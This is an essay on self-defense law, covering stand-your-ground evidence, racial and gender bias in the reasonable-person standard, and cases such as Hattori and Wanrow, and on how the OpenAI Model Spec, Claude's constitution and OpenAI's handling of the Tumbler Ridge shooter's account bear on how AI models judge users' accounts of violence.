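In January, RAND (2026) published the fifth and last scheduled edition of its review of gun policy research, covering 207 studies. Napoletano (2026), in *What 30 years of US gun policy research actually reveals*, reports that the review found "supportive evidence" that stand-your-ground laws increase both total and firearm homicides. That is the project's highest rating, according to RAND's *Evidence About Effects of Gun Policies Grows* (2023). Gun-rights advocates object to the review's funding. Williams, in *Billionaire-funded 5th edition of RAND’s gun policy report*, complains that Arnold Ventures, a philanthropy he considers hostile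 to gun owners, paid for it. That is a reason to read the review closely, but Williams identifies no error in the studies on stand-your-ground laws. A more serious limitation is that research on defensive gun use is thin, and researchers who can count deaths have no good count of victims who survived because they did not hesitate.

### Deterrence and fairness to victims

Evidence is weak for the argument that criminals will attack fewer people if the law lets more victims shoot back. John Lott reported in 2010 that earlier castle doctrine laws had reduced murder and violent crime, but Cheng and Hoekstra found no deterrent effect, and their estimates were precise enough to rule out a meaningful one.

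Some arguments against a duty to retreat rest on fairness rather than crime rates. Florida's legislators wrote that no victim should have to "surrender his or her personal safety to a criminal" or "needlessly retreat" from an attack. On this view, it is wrong to prosecute a woman for standing her ground against an unlawful attack in a parking lot where she had a right to be. Robert Schopp and others add that freedom of movement is part of a person's autonomy, and that nobody can compensate her for losing it. Supporters also argue that people who decide in a split second deserve some leeway from prosecutors who have months to study the decision.

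The point about leeway is the most persuasive. The claim about safety is weaker, because the traditional duty to retreat applied only to people who knew they could leave in complete safety. They had to give up their pride and their freedom to stay, which matter, but most people would not kill for either. The law can also protect people who aren't blameless. The Rockefeller Institute's *Stand-Your-Ground, the Castle Doctrine, and Public Safety* cites a Florida study in which nearly 60% of those who claimed self-defense after a killing had been arrested before, though people with arrest records can be victims too. Critics also point to racial gaps in how often officials rule killings justified.

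### Which law a model should use

A model with users in Clearwater, Berlin and Shanghai has to choose among these rules, or find a way not to.

An AI model could apply local law, meaning the law of the place where the fight happened. It needs that law to answer a question such as "Can the police charge me?", and it has to ask where the fight happened because the user may be writing from somewhere else. It also has to keep up with changes such as Florida's reversal of the burden of proof. Local law is less suitable for judging who was in the wrong. A taxi driver who shot a passenger instead of driving away would be justified on one side of a state line and a criminal on the other, although he did the same thing. The model would also have to approve of shooting a bicycle thief wherever the law permits it.

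No country has the strictest self-defense law on every point. Germany allows more force in defense of property than New York does, but requires more warning from someone with a gun. To make an AI apply the strictest rules to everyone, so that it never approves a killing that some country punishes, a developer would have to combine New York's duty to retreat, the American requirement of reasonable belief, Germany's rules on firearms and Canada's attention to the defender's own role. No legislature has adopted that combination, and it would condemn many people who acted lawfully. A woman who hears from a chatbot that she should have run may believe she committed a crime, and may say so to the police.

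The six laws have more in common than their differences suggest. All of them require an unlawful attack, or at least a belief in one. None permits force for revenge once the defender knows the attack is over, or killing when he knows a push would be enough. A model could defend a verdict on these grounds to a user in any of the six places. But the shared rules don't settle whether a defender is excused for an honest but careless mistake, whether he may use force over a stolen bicycle, or whether he must leave if he can, and people are often arguing about exactly these questions.

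The model could also **state the disagreement** between jurisdictions. This is accurate and treats users as adults, but it makes answers longer. It also lets a man who wants to feel vindicated pick whichever country's law supports him, and it doesn't help a woman whose former partner is pounding on the door.

These options suit different requests. If someone asks about legal consequences, the model should give the local law. If someone asks what to do next, the strictest rule has little downside, because leaving when it is safe is lawful everywhere, and the model can recommend it without implying that a victim who stayed did wrong. If someone asks whether force was justified, the model should start from the rules that jurisdictions share and mention a difference between jurisdictions only when it would change the answer.

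In Drejka's case, a model can therefore say that the shooting was wrong because McGlockton was backing away, and add that a court in England would focus on what Drejka honestly believed. The core doesn't settle the taxi driver's case, since the passenger really was attacking him with a knife. The model would have to say that most American states would not hold his failure to drive away against him, that eleven might, and that the passenger died but could have lived if the driver had driven away.

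## Whether the reasonable person carries racial and gender bias

Critics argue that when the law requires a defender's fear to be reasonable, prejudice can influence the verdict. Jurors tend to regard a belief as reasonable if most people would have shared it, and in the United States most people's fear of strangers depends partly on race. The reasonableness test can therefore excuse a defender whose fear came from the other person's race.

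Suppose the woman in the parking lot shoots and kills a Black stranger who is reaching into his jacket for his phone. If he had been white, she would have waited one more second, and he would have lived. Jurors who would have been just as quick to fear a Black man may still find her belief reasonable.

The claim about jurors is only partly right. In Tobia's experiments, people mostly put the reasonable amount of something between the average and the ideal, so common behavior influenced their answers but did not fully determine them. Psychologists have tested the claim about fear more directly.

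### Whether race changes what people see

In *The Police Officer's Dilemma* (2002), Joshua Correll and colleagues had people play a video game in which each picture showed a Black or white man holding either a gun or a harmless object, such as a phone or wallet. Players had less than a second to press "shoot" or "don't shoot." They were faster to shoot an armed man if he was Black and faster to spare an unarmed man if he was white. When the researchers shortened the time limit, players also shot unarmed Black men by mistake more often than unarmed white men. Black and white players showed about the same bias.

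Yara Mekawi and Konrad Bresin combined the results of 42 such studies in 2015. The differences in reaction time were in the same direction but small, at little more than a tenth of a standard deviation. Some research on police officers has found the opposite. In a 2016 study by Lois James and colleagues, officers facing life-size video scenarios took longer to shoot armed Black suspects than armed white ones, and were less likely to shoot unarmed Black suspects. The officers knew that researchers were watching, which may have made them more careful. The evidence supports a modest average bias in split-second decisions, but it doesn't show how often that bias causes a real shooting.

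Race can also affect how people remember a fight. *Racialized Self-Defense* (Park, 2022) describes an experiment in which Justin Levinson had people read about a fistfight, distracted them for ten to fifteen minutes, and then quizzed them. They recalled aggressive details more easily when the main character was Black than when he was white. They were also more likely to falsely remember aggressive acts when the character was Black. These errors did not correlate with the racial preferences people expressed openly. A witness to the fight outside the bar could make the same errors in good faith and report them to a chatbot as facts.

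### Two of Armour's defendants

The best-known version of the critique is Armour's *Negrophobia and Reasonable Racism* (1997). Armour, a law professor, imagines a woman withdrawing cash in a bank lobby on a rainy night. A young Black man in a trench coat comes in and reaches inside it. She panics and points a pistol at him. He thrusts out his hand, which holds his wallet, and shouts at her not to shoot. She kills him. Armour then gives her three defenses, each in the voice of a different character, and rejects them all.

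The **reasonable racist** argues that most people would have been equally afraid. A 1990 University of Chicago study gives him some evidence, since more than half of Americans in it agreed that Black people tend to be prone to violence. Armour replies that a belief can be typical without being reasonable. He imagines a seventeenth-century shopkeeper who shoots an old woman because he thinks she is a witch about to cast a spell. Most of his neighbors might have shared his belief, but few people today would call the killing reasonable.

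In other areas of law, courts already reject the argument that conduct is reasonable because it is common. In the *T.J. Hooper* case, a tugboat owner argued that he hadn't needed to install a safety device because most other owners had not installed one. Judge Learned Hand answered that a whole industry can be too slow to take precautions. Armour thinks jurors should likewise hold defendants to the country's commitment against racial discrimination, even if most people fall short of it.

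Mayo Moran, a Canadian legal scholar, developed this reply into a general theory in *Rethinking the Reasonable Person* (2003). In *McHale v Watson*, an Australian case she discusses, a twelve-year-old boy threw a sharpened piece of metal at a post and hit a girl in the eye. The judges excused him largely because boys of that age do such things. Moran objects that courts that treat normal behavior as reasonable perpetuate any unfairness in it, including the greater freedom people give boys. She would ask whether the person paid enough attention to other people's interests, assuming that everyone's interests count equally. By that standard, the woman in the bank lobby acted unreasonably if she would have given a white customer more time.

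Moran's reading defeats the reasonable racist's defense in principle, but it is harder to apply in a jury room, because the jurors who set the ideal may share his fear. An AI model that learned what is reasonable from what people usually write has a similar problem. A specification that uses the word "reasonable" should therefore define it as what people owe each other, and explicitly rule out counting a common prejudice in a defender's favor.

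Armour uses the term **involuntary negrophobe** for a defendant who argues that she couldn't help her fear of Black people because it came from trauma. A Black man once mugged her, and she developed a stress disorder that makes her panic around Black people. A similar claim had already succeeded in Florida, where a judge awarded disability benefits to Ruth Jandrucko, a 59-year-old white woman who developed such a phobia after a mugging at work and said she could no longer work around Black people. Appeals courts upheld the award.

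Armour answers that courts would lose their reputation for neutrality if they accepted fear of a race as a defense to killing, and he doubts that such a phobia is free of prejudice. He quotes Micaela di Leonardo, a former rape crisis counselor. After a Black man raped her, she lectured police officers, relatives and friends that the stereotype about Black men and rape was false. But she also came to fear unfamiliar Black and brown men, though not unfamiliar men in general.

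The first answer is uncomfortable because it would punish someone for the sake of the courts' reputation even if she had no control over what she did. It is better to distinguish justification from excuse. Her trauma may reduce her blame, but it gave her no right to shoot a man who was taking out his wallet. A chatbot can tell a user with this history that the panic is understandable and that the other man did nothing to deserve an attack.

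### What a group crime rate says about one stranger

Armour's remaining character, the **intelligent Bayesian**, is named after Thomas Bayes, whose theorem shows how to update a probability when new evidence arrives. This character says he has nothing against Black people and is only following the statistics. When Armour wrote, Black people made up 12% of the American population and 62% of those arrested for armed robbery. Their arrest rate for that crime was therefore about twelve times everyone else's (62 ÷ 12 ≈ 5.2, compared with 38 ÷ 88 ≈ 0.43).

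Armour suspects that biased policing inflates this ratio but accepts it for the sake of argument. He replies that twelve times a tiny risk is still a tiny risk. He compares two drawers of a thousand marbles, one with a single red marble and the other with twelve, where the rest are green. Anyone who reaches into the second drawer will still almost certainly draw a green marble.

In 1994, fewer than 2% of Black men were arrested for a violent crime. Armour treats 2% as the chance that the man in the bank lobby is about to attack, though he notes that this figure is far too high because it includes arrests for domestic violence and barroom brawls. Even at 2%, if fifty women in fifty lobbies each shot such a man, they would kill 49 innocent men.

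A more realistic calculation starts with a single encounter. Suppose that among strangers who walk into a bank lobby, 1 in 100,000 from one group and 12 in 100,000 from another intend to rob the customer inside. We made up these rates and kept only the ratio of twelve. To update each rate based on the stranger's behavior, we convert it to odds and multiply by how many times more common that behavior is among robbers than among harmless people.

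| What the woman sees | Chance of robbery, lower-rate group | Chance of robbery, higher-rate group |
|---|---|---|
| A man walks in | 0.001% | 0.012% |
| He reaches into his coat (assumed 10 times as common among robbers) | 0.01% | 0.12% |
| He behaves in a way 12,000 times as common among robbers | 11% | 59% |
| He behaves in a way a million times as common among robbers, such as pointing a gun and demanding the cash | 91% | 99% |

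The first two rows support Armour. A man from the higher-rate group who reaches into his coat is still harmless more than 99.8% of the time, because nearly everyone in a bank lobby is there to use the bank. In the last row, the robber's behavior makes his group almost irrelevant.

The third row is the strongest case for the Bayesian. With the same strong but incomplete evidence, the chance of robbery is 11% for one man and 59% for the other. Under the parking-lot example's particular assumptions, shooting became the less harmful choice at about 59%. So a group rate can matter in a narrow range of cases, and arithmetic alone doesn't refute the Bayesian.

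Even there, the woman would have to judge the man's behavior without letting his race influence her. Armour argues that stereotypes lead people to interpret ambiguous movements as violent. If she finds the man's movements more menacing because he is Black and then also adjusts for the crime rate, she counts his race twice. She also counts some of the same information twice if race is only a rough indicator of poverty and she has already considered the neighborhood. The twelvefold ratio comes from national arrests, and nobody knows the ratio among people entering that bank.

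Armour's main answer is that a belief can be rational while acting on it is unreasonable, because of the harm a mistake would do. He might be content to say his dog is on its chain if being wrong would mean only hosing down the lawn chairs. With the same evidence, he would check before letting his one-year-old niece play in the yard. If people shoot Black strangers sooner, innocent men die, and others have to avoid banks and shops or move about timidly so that nobody takes them for criminals.

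Waiting also slightly increases the woman's risk. Armour answers that people routinely accept small risks for the sake of other values, for example by letting teenagers drive. The woman could fairly object that society shares the risk from teenage drivers, whereas she faces this one alone. But a man she shot by mistake would also suffer the harm alone, and he would have done nothing wrong. A specification could therefore require a model to judge whether a stranger is dangerous by what he did and to disregard his race.

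### The killing of Yoshihiro Hattori

On October 17, 1992, Yoshihiro Hattori, a sixteen-year-old Japanese exchange student in Baton Rouge, Louisiana, was looking for a Halloween party with his friend Webb Haymaker. According to Quimbee's summary of the later civil case, *Hattori v. Peairs*, they rang the bell at the wrong house. Bonnie Peairs opened the door, slammed it when Haymaker tried to speak, and told her husband Rodney to get his gun. The boys were already leaving when Rodney opened the door, and Hattori turned back toward him, laughing and saying they were there for the party. Rodney shouted "Freeze!" and shot him once in the chest.

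*'Yoshi Day' To Mark Anniversary* (The Seattle Times, 1993) reports that the gun was a .44 Magnum revolver with a hunting scope. Hattori's father thought it was so big that his son may not have recognized it as a weapon. A translator testified that the boy would not have understood "Freeze!" as a warning. The prosecutor argued that Peairs should have identified the danger, or stayed inside and called the police. Peairs's lawyers told the jurors that Hattori had moved in a strange and frightening way.

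The jury acquitted Peairs of manslaughter after three hours, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Jury Acquits Man Who Shot Japanese Youth* (1993). Hattori's parents then sued him and won. PastPaperHero's *Hattori v. Peairs*, a case summary, reports that the appeals court considered Peairs's fear objectively unreasonable even if it was sincere. Civil courts require less proof than criminal courts, which may explain the different results, but the jurors may also have imagined themselves in Peairs's position.

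Cynthia Lee, a law professor, discusses the case in *Race and Self-Defense* (1996) and argues that critics should look beyond stereotypes of Black men, since the image of Asians as foreigners may have made Hattori seem more threatening. The evidence that it did is suggestive at best. Haymaker, who was white and dressed as an accident victim, was also at the door when Bonnie Peairs became frightened, and his costume may have alarmed her.

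Lee also wants jurors to judge the fear and the act separately. A defendant can have good reason to be afraid but no good reason to kill. Jurors who thought anyone would have been startled by Hattori could still have asked why Peairs didn't close the door. This distinction is useful for a chatbot because users who describe a shooting often spend most of the story on how frightened they were.

### Switching the races

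Lee's best-known proposal is race-switching. The judge would ask jurors to imagine the same events with the races exchanged, and to reconsider the case if their view changes. Jurors in the Baton Rouge case would have imagined a Japanese American homeowner shooting a laughing white teenager in a Halloween costume.

*Combating The Colorblind Courtroom* (Lee, 2026) describes an Alaskan judge who gave such an instruction. An unarmed white eighteen-year-old had shoved a Black sixteen-year-old in a school parking lot, and the younger boy had hit him on the head with a claw hammer. The mostly white jury acquitted the sixteen-year-old on every count, though nobody knows whether it would have done so without the instruction. At least three states have adopted model versions, but Lee reports that most judges resist the idea and consider it improper to draw attention to race.

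Lee replies that people guard against their biases better when someone makes race an explicit issue. Park's experiment casts some doubt on this. She gave 270 people a story based on the Goetz subway shooting, with photographs showing either Black or white victims. The defense lawyer's statement contained open racial appeals, veiled ones or none. Park expected veiled appeals to activate readers' biases more than open ones, but she found no statistically significant difference. She could have missed a small effect, since each of the six groups had about 45 people. She also didn't test a race-switching instruction.

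Tests of more general warnings about unconscious bias have also been disappointing. McCormick-Huhn (2026) reports in *Debiasing Juror Decisions Using Intersectionality* that 17 jurisdictions have adopted such instructions, and that the two researchers tested in experiments were potentially ineffective. She suspects that the wording was too general, and notes approvingly that Lee's version names the races of the people involved. *Can Explicit Instructions Reduce Expressions of Implicit Bias*, a mock-juror study that found only subtle effects, warns that a badly written instruction could make jurors more confident without making them less biased.

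Race-switching suits an AI model better than it suits a juror. A juror still remembers the first version of the story when considering the second, but a developer can give a model each version in a separate conversation and compare the answers. Researchers already measure bias in models this way. The comparison can show that race changed a verdict but not which verdict was right, and a model that wrongly approves of both shootings would pass the test.

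### State v. Wanrow

The gender critique starts from the fights people imagine when they think of self-defense. *The Rhetoric of Self-Defense* (Kim, 2008) identifies two standard stories: a barroom brawl in which one of two men pulls a weapon, and a murderous stranger who steps out of an alley. Both involve a sudden attack and a defender whom people usually picture as a man. The man outside the bar fits the first story well, but Yvonne Wanrow fit neither.

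In August 1972, Wanrow's son told her friend Shirley Hooper, in Spokane, Washington, that a man had tried to drag him into a house. Hooper learned the same day that a neighbor, William Wesler, had allegedly molested her daughter. Police told Hooper they couldn't arrest him until Monday. Wanrow came over with a pistol in her handbag, and the two women and two of Wanrow's relatives stayed up all night with eight children in the house.

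At about five in the morning, Wanrow's brother-in-law went to confront Wesler without telling the women. Wesler, who was drunk, came back with him, walked into the house and refused to leave. Wesler was six feet two, while Wanrow was five feet four and had a broken leg and a crutch. She testified that she turned around, found him right behind her and shot him almost by reflex. Wesler died, and she wounded a man who had come with him. A jury convicted her of murder and assault.

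The state's supreme court reversed the convictions, partly because prosecutors had used a recording of an emergency call that state law barred from court. Justice Robert Utter (1977), in *State v. Wanrow*, also found two faults in the judge's self-defense instruction to the jury. The instruction limited jurors to circumstances "at or immediately before the killing", which excluded what Wanrow had heard about Wesler hours earlier. It also described the defender as a man and told jurors that he could not normally use a deadly weapon against an attacker's bare hands.

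Utter wrote that women had little access to training in how to fight off a man without using a weapon. He concluded that Wanrow was entitled to have the jury consider her own perceptions, including those that came from the country's history of sex discrimination. Only four of the eight justices endorsed this part of the opinion, because the fifth who voted to reverse relied only on the recording. It became influential anyway. *State of Washington v. Wanrow*, by the Center for Constitutional Rights, which argued her case, calls the ruling the first in the country to recognize the legal problems of women who defend themselves or their children against men. Wanrow later pleaded guilty to reduced charges and received probation.

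Coker and Harrison argue in *The Story of Wanrow* that race mattered as much as sex to whether Wanrow could get a fair trial, though law school textbooks present the case as one about sex. Wanrow was Native American and Wesler was white. Utter's opinion paid close attention to her perceptions, but it upheld the trial judge's refusal to hear an expert on how her culture had affected them.

### Expert evidence on battering

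Around the time of *Wanrow*, the psychologist Lenore Walker was developing the theory of **battered woman syndrome**. She described a repeating cycle of rising tension, violence and remorse that can leave a woman convinced that nothing she does will help. Lawyers began calling experts to explain this to juries. Many jurors assumed that a woman who stayed with a violent man couldn't have been very afraid of him. An expert could tell them that leaving is often dangerous and that a woman may recognize signs of an attack that outsiders would miss.

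In *R v Lavallee* in 1990, the Supreme Court of Canada upheld the use of expert evidence on battered women and restored Angelique Lavallee's acquittal. She had shot her violent partner in the back of the head as he left the room, after he threatened to get her later if she didn't kill him first. Justice Bertha Wilson reasoned that jurors could not fairly judge what Lavallee perceived without understanding the relationship.

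Some feminists objected to how lawyers used the theory. Elizabeth Schneider, one of Wanrow's lawyers, warned that the word "syndrome" makes a woman sound ill. Jurors may then pity her for misjudging a danger she had judged correctly, and treat her justified act as merely excused. The theory also favors women who seem passive. A woman who had fought back before, or whom jurors stereotype as strong or aggressive, might not match the expert's description, although she was in just as much danger.

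These objections are persuasive, but they apply more to the diagnosis than to the evidence of abuse. A woman's knowledge that her husband goes quiet before he beats her helps show whether an attack was near, and a jury can use it without deciding whether she had a disorder. A chatbot should treat a history of abuse the same way, as information about what the other person was likely to do.

### How much of the defendant belongs in the test

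*Wanrow* raises a difficulty for anyone who wants to make the reasonable person standard fairer. If the reasonable person shares the defendant's size, sex, injuries, culture, memories and fears, jurors end up comparing the defendant with herself. A fully individualized test would acquit anyone whose fear was sincere, so it would help a man who is terrified of every Black stranger as well as Wanrow.

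Nourse, in *Upending Status*, a review of Lee's later book, describes the worry that the reasonable person may absorb "the unreason of prejudice." Dropping the requirement of reasonableness would also let prejudice excuse force, because a test of honest belief like England's would excuse a sincere racist even if no juror shared his prejudice. Simons counts only four American jurisdictions with a purely subjective test, and argues that sincerity alone shouldn't be a full defense.

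Armour suggests a way to draw the line when he points out that a battered woman's beliefs may be more accurate than the jurors'. She knows this particular man from experience, while they may be relying on myths about women who stay. A woman mugged by a Black man, by contrast, learns nothing from it about the next Black man she meets. Physical traits such as Wanrow's broken leg also belong in the test, because they determine what a person can do to escape or fight back. A trait that only makes someone quicker to feel afraid can reduce blame, but it shouldn't justify the force.

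A model can apply this distinction by asking what the user knew about the other person and what the user was physically able to do. The distinction isn't always sharp. For example, a woman may have learned from years of harassment to notice when a man is following her. That skill comes partly from her experience with other people, but it may be accurate even when she has never seen the man before.

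### Evidence from verdicts and homicide records

Jurors' values can affect even what they believe the facts are. In *The Self-Defensive Cognition of Self-Defense* (2008), Dan Kahan and Donald Braman gave a large sample of Americans stories modeled on *Norman* and *Goetz*. People with egalitarian values tended to side with the abused wife and against the subway shooter, while people who favored traditional hierarchies tended to do the opposite. They also disagreed about facts such as how much danger the defendant was in. Instructions defining "reasonable" may therefore not be enough, because jurors can apply the same definition to different beliefs about what happened. A developer who has people grade a model's verdicts on such stories should expect the same split, and should check whether the graders share one outlook.

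Official rulings on whether a killing was justified differ widely by the race of the killer and the victim. In 2013 John Roman of the Urban Institute, an American research organization, analyzed FBI records of homicides from 2005 to 2010. Authorities had classified 11.4% of killings as justified when the killer was white and the victim Black, but only 1.2% when the killer was Black and the victim white. When both were white, the figure was about 2%. The gap narrowed but did not disappear when Roman accounted for factors such as whether the killer and victim were strangers.

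Roman's data could not show whether a killing happened in the killer's home, who started the fight, or whether the person killed was committing a burglary. If white homeowners shoot Black burglars more often than Black homeowners shoot white ones, the records would show a racial gap even if every ruling were fair.

A 2015 study by Nicole Ackermann and colleagues examined 204 Florida cases in which defendants had relied on the stand-your-ground law, using a newspaper's database and court documents. The researchers took into account who had started the confrontation, whether the defendant had pursued the victim or could have retreated, and whether the victim was unarmed. The odds of a conviction were still about twice as high when the victim was white, although the margin of error ran from barely any difference to about four times the odds. The study strengthens the case that race affects outcomes,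 but it can't separate the effect of the word "reasonable" from the effect of decisions that police and prosecutors made before trial.

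## What OpenAI's and Anthropic's published rules take from these tests

AI developers face many of the questions that divide courts and legislatures, and OpenAI and Anthropic have published some of their answers. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude contain several ideas familiar from criminal law, such as imminent harm and the reasonable person. But both companies apply these ideas mainly to the model's own actions, so they are little help in deciding who was in the wrong outside the bar.

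### A stranger outside the house

The Model Spec ranks its instructions by authority. In the edition dated October 27, 2025 (OpenAI, 2025), no user or developer can override a "root" instruction, but even a hint from the user can override a "guideline". Under one section, the model should try to prevent imminent real-world harm. When it sees evidence that someone may soon hurt another person or get hurt, it should give a warning and suggest where to find help, but it should not contact the authorities on its own initiative.

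In one of the Spec's examples, a user has a stranger outside her house at night. The rule suits this problem well because the model can advise her to lock the doors and call the police, which is right if the man is a burglar and does little harm if he is a neighbor looking for his cat.

The Spec's rule resembles the legal imminence test, but it determines when a model should speak up rather than when a person may hurt someone. Much weaker evidence is enough because an unnecessary warning only briefly annoys the user.

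Suppose she adds that she has a shotgun and asks whether she may fire if he comes through the door. A lawyer would want to know which state she lives in, whether the man is breaking in or knocking, and whether he has a right to be there. The 2025 Spec contains no such questions, and its general principles support different answers. OpenAI rules out any use of its models to facilitate severe harms such as "acts of violence", but the examples it gives are atrocities like genocide and torture. It also lists advice that helps a user "carry out a violent act" among the harms to avoid, and doesn't distinguish assault from lawful defense. But it promises ChatGPT's users easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information, which surely includes when they may shoot.

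OpenAI's Model Spec says that if two root-level principles conflict, the model should default to inaction. That makes sense when the model is about to delete someone's files, but it is a poor default when a woman holding a shotgun at her door asks for advice, because she will have to decide what to do whether or not the model answers.

### Reasonableness, proportion and local law in the Spec

In its Spec, OpenAI has the model assume that users resemble an "average, reasonable human being." This assumption helps the model guess what a user wants, whereas a court uses the reasonable person standard to test a defendant's conduct. The phrase sounds like that standard, and it joins the two ideas that Tobia found in ordinary judgments of what is reasonable.

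Assuming that the user is reasonable can go wrong when he is describing a fight, because it comes close to assuming that his fear was reasonable, which is what the model has to judge. The assumption also doesn't cover the other man, who isn't a user and can't correct the story.

The rules for agents, meaning models that act for a user by running programs or sending emails, are closer to the tests of force. OpenAI requires an agent's actions to be proportionate. In September 2025 it added a principle, described in its *Model Release Notes*, that an agent should also prefer reversible approaches and "favor minimal disruption." Choosing the least disruptive way to finish a task resembles necessity, and abandoning a task that would still do too much damage resembles proportionality. Neither requirement covers how a model should judge a user who punches someone.

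*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the newest edition of the spec moves the side-effects principle from root level to user level, so a user can now explicitly override it. The change may make little practical difference. Self-defense law has no equivalent override, because a defender can't waive his attacker's protection against excessive force.

The Spec also requires the model to comply with applicable laws, and OpenAI promises to be open about significant changes it makes to a model's behavior because of local law, especially where human rights are at stake. This resembles the choice between Florida's law and Germany's, but it settles only what the model and the company may lawfully do, and a model in Clearwater could lawfully judge Drejka's use of force either justified or unjustified.

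None of these clauses explains how to judge whether someone's use of force was justified. A model trained on the 2025 Spec would have to rely on whatever it had learned elsewhere about law and morality.

### The October 2026 edition

Two of the five core values in the October 29, 2026, edition of OpenAI's Model Spec are relevant to a fight. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimizing harm means respecting firm safety boundaries and accounting for the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions. Acting with care means considering the circumstances of the people affected and following relevant social and professional norms.

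Care is the more promising value for judging a fight, because the stranger on the pavement is one of the people affected and self-defense law is arguably a relevant norm. But graders checking an answer for care would still have to decide for themselves whether the punch was excessive. One might mark a model down for approving of violence, and another for blaming a victim.

Mowshowitz considers the new edition similar to the old one in philosophy and in practice, with the same red lines. His main criticism is that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so a model can't learn from them what to do in difficult cases. The older example of the stranger outside the house has the same weakness, since almost any principle would lead a model to advise calling the police. A model would learn much more from an example in which the user has already opened the door with a gun in his hand.

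OpenAI's new passage on reflection could help in such a case. OpenAI asks the model to consider how users might respond if they saw consequences they had overlooked or had a chance to think again, and gives the example of someone who might regret an angry email. The model should raise such points without treating its prediction of what the user will decide as the user's decision. This kind of reply could have helped Peter Khill, who took a shotgun outside to confront a man in Khill's truck. A model could have told him that he was safe indoors, that the police could deal with the truck, and that going out might force him to decide whether to shoot. It is less clear that the user should have the final choice when someone else may die.

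### Judgment in Claude's constitution

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution relies more openly on judgment than OpenAI's rules do. Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's emphasis on character and virtue, and thinks the October update may have increased the difference.

Anthropic acknowledges that rules are more predictable and transparent than judgment, that violations of them are easier to identify, and that it is harder to argue a model out of following them. But its few absolute prohibitions cover extreme acts, such as helping to create biological weapons, and none concerns a fight between two people.

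Anthropic prefers judgment elsewhere for two main reasons. First, rules often fail to cover a situation and lead to bad results when a model follows them rigidly. Second, a narrow rule can teach a model something much broader. Anthropic's example is a rule to recommend professional help in every emotional conversation, even when this doesn't serve the person. Claude might conclude from such training that it cares more about covering itself than about the person. A rule against ever approving of violence would carry the same risk. A model that had to condemn the man outside the bar whatever the stranger was doing could learn that avoiding blame matters more than getting the facts right.

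For requests that might lead to harm, the constitution lists factors for Claude to weigh. Several have rough counterparts in self-defense law.

| Factor for Claude | Nearest question about a fight |
|---|---|
| How likely the harm is | How likely was an attack, given what the defender could see? |
| How severe it is and whether it is reversible | Was the force deadly or nondeadly? |
| How many people it affects | Did the defender endanger bystanders? |
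| Whether it would happen without Claude's help | Would the threat have ended without force? |
| Whether the person at risk consented | Did both men agree to fight? |
| How vulnerable the people involved are | How did they compare in age, size and strength? |

The comparison has limits, because the factors concern Claude's own part in a harm. Claude also has to consider whether it would cause the harm directly or help someone who then chose to cause it, which has no close counterpart in a dispute over a punch. The list also leaves out two things a court would need, a separate factor for how soon the harm would come and a discount for harm to an attacker.

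The missing discount matters when a woman asks how to break out of a stranglehold. Good instructions make it more likely that her attacker will be seriously injured, and the listed factors alone would count that injury in full. A sensible model would help her anyway, and the constitution also warns against needless refusals. But the model's reason for helping her would come from its background knowledge of self-defense.

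Anthropic also suggests that Claude imagine a thousand different people sending the same message and choose the reply that would work best as a policy for all of them. A jury, by contrast, judges one defendant after hours of testimony. If a thousand people ask whether they may shoot an intruder, perhaps 990 are frightened or curious and ten hope to disguise a murder. A reply that explains the local rule, and adds that shooting someone who is running away is usually a crime, is useful to the first group and gives the second very little help. Claude could not tell all thousand that shooting would be justified, because that depends on facts that differ from person to person.

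### Who gains power from a standard

Mor, Abend, Keydar and Shany, a group with expertise in law and language technology, criticize this reliance on judgment. They argue that open standards shift power to whoever applies them, because that person's view determines what the norm requires.

Courts limit this power by explaining their decisions and allowing appeals. In *Goetz*, the lower courts gave reasons for their subjective reading of the statute, so prosecutors could challenge it and New York's highest court could correct it. When Claude tells a user that his punch was excessive, no higher court reviews that judgment, and the man he punched will probably never learn of the conversation.

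Anthropic's two reasons concern how well Claude will judge, so they don't fully answer critics who are asking who gets to judge. Anthropic would keep its power under rules because it would write them, but outsiders could see in advance what the company had decided, and object. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* similarly favors written guidance because people and institutions need clearer expectations of how models should behave and what tradeoffs they embody.

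The criticism is especially strong for violence, where people with different values disagree even about how much danger a defendant was in. If a model's verdicts consistently favored one side, nobody could tell by reading a constitution that relies on the model's wisdom. Researchers could detect the pattern by testing the model, but they would still need an agreed standard to say which verdicts were wrong.

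### Tumbler Ridge

A company has to decide when to tell the police about a user, as well as what its model says about violence. In June 2025, OpenAI banned an account belonging to Jesse Van Rootselaar, who lived in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI's systems had flagged the account for misuse connected with violence, and employees discussed whether to alert the police. The company decided not to, because it saw no "credible and imminent planning."

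On February 10, 2026, Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed her mother and brother at home. She then went to the town's secondary school and killed five students and an educational assistant before killing herself, according to *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting* (Chiang, 2026).

By the standards of self-defense law, OpenAI was right that no attack was imminent in June, about eight months before the killings. In *Ha v. State*, an Alaska court rejected a self-defense claim from a man who shot another man in the back after a gap of about thirteen hours. But OpenAI was deciding whether to make a phone call, not whether to use deadly force.

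After the killings, OpenAI loosened its threshold so that it can refer a user who has not named a target, a weapon or a time. It told the Canadian government that it would have reported Van Rootselaar's account under the new criteria. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* describes a similar effort to train ChatGPT to draw lines when a conversation moves toward threats or "real-world planning."

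Nobody knows whether a report in June would have prevented the killings. The Royal Canadian Mounted Police said officers had already visited the family's home several times over mental health concerns and had once seized guns there, which they later returned. Officers might have added OpenAI's report to that file and done nothing more, or they might have seen a pattern that neither they nor the company could see alone.

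The question is now in court in California. Victims' families had already filed seven lawsuits when another 30 plaintiffs, including teachers and students, announced theirs in early September. *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (The Canadian Press, 2026) reports that British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed the new suits on OpenAI for leaving a mediation process and called its departure "inexcusable". OpenAI responded with dozens of motions to dismiss, according to *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026).

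The province then brought its own case, which its attorney general, Niki Sharma, announced on September 21 (Mall, 2026, *B.C. is filing lawsuit against OpenAI in California*). The province is suing over the company's failure to notify the authorities about the shooter's chats, according to Moon (2026, *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*).

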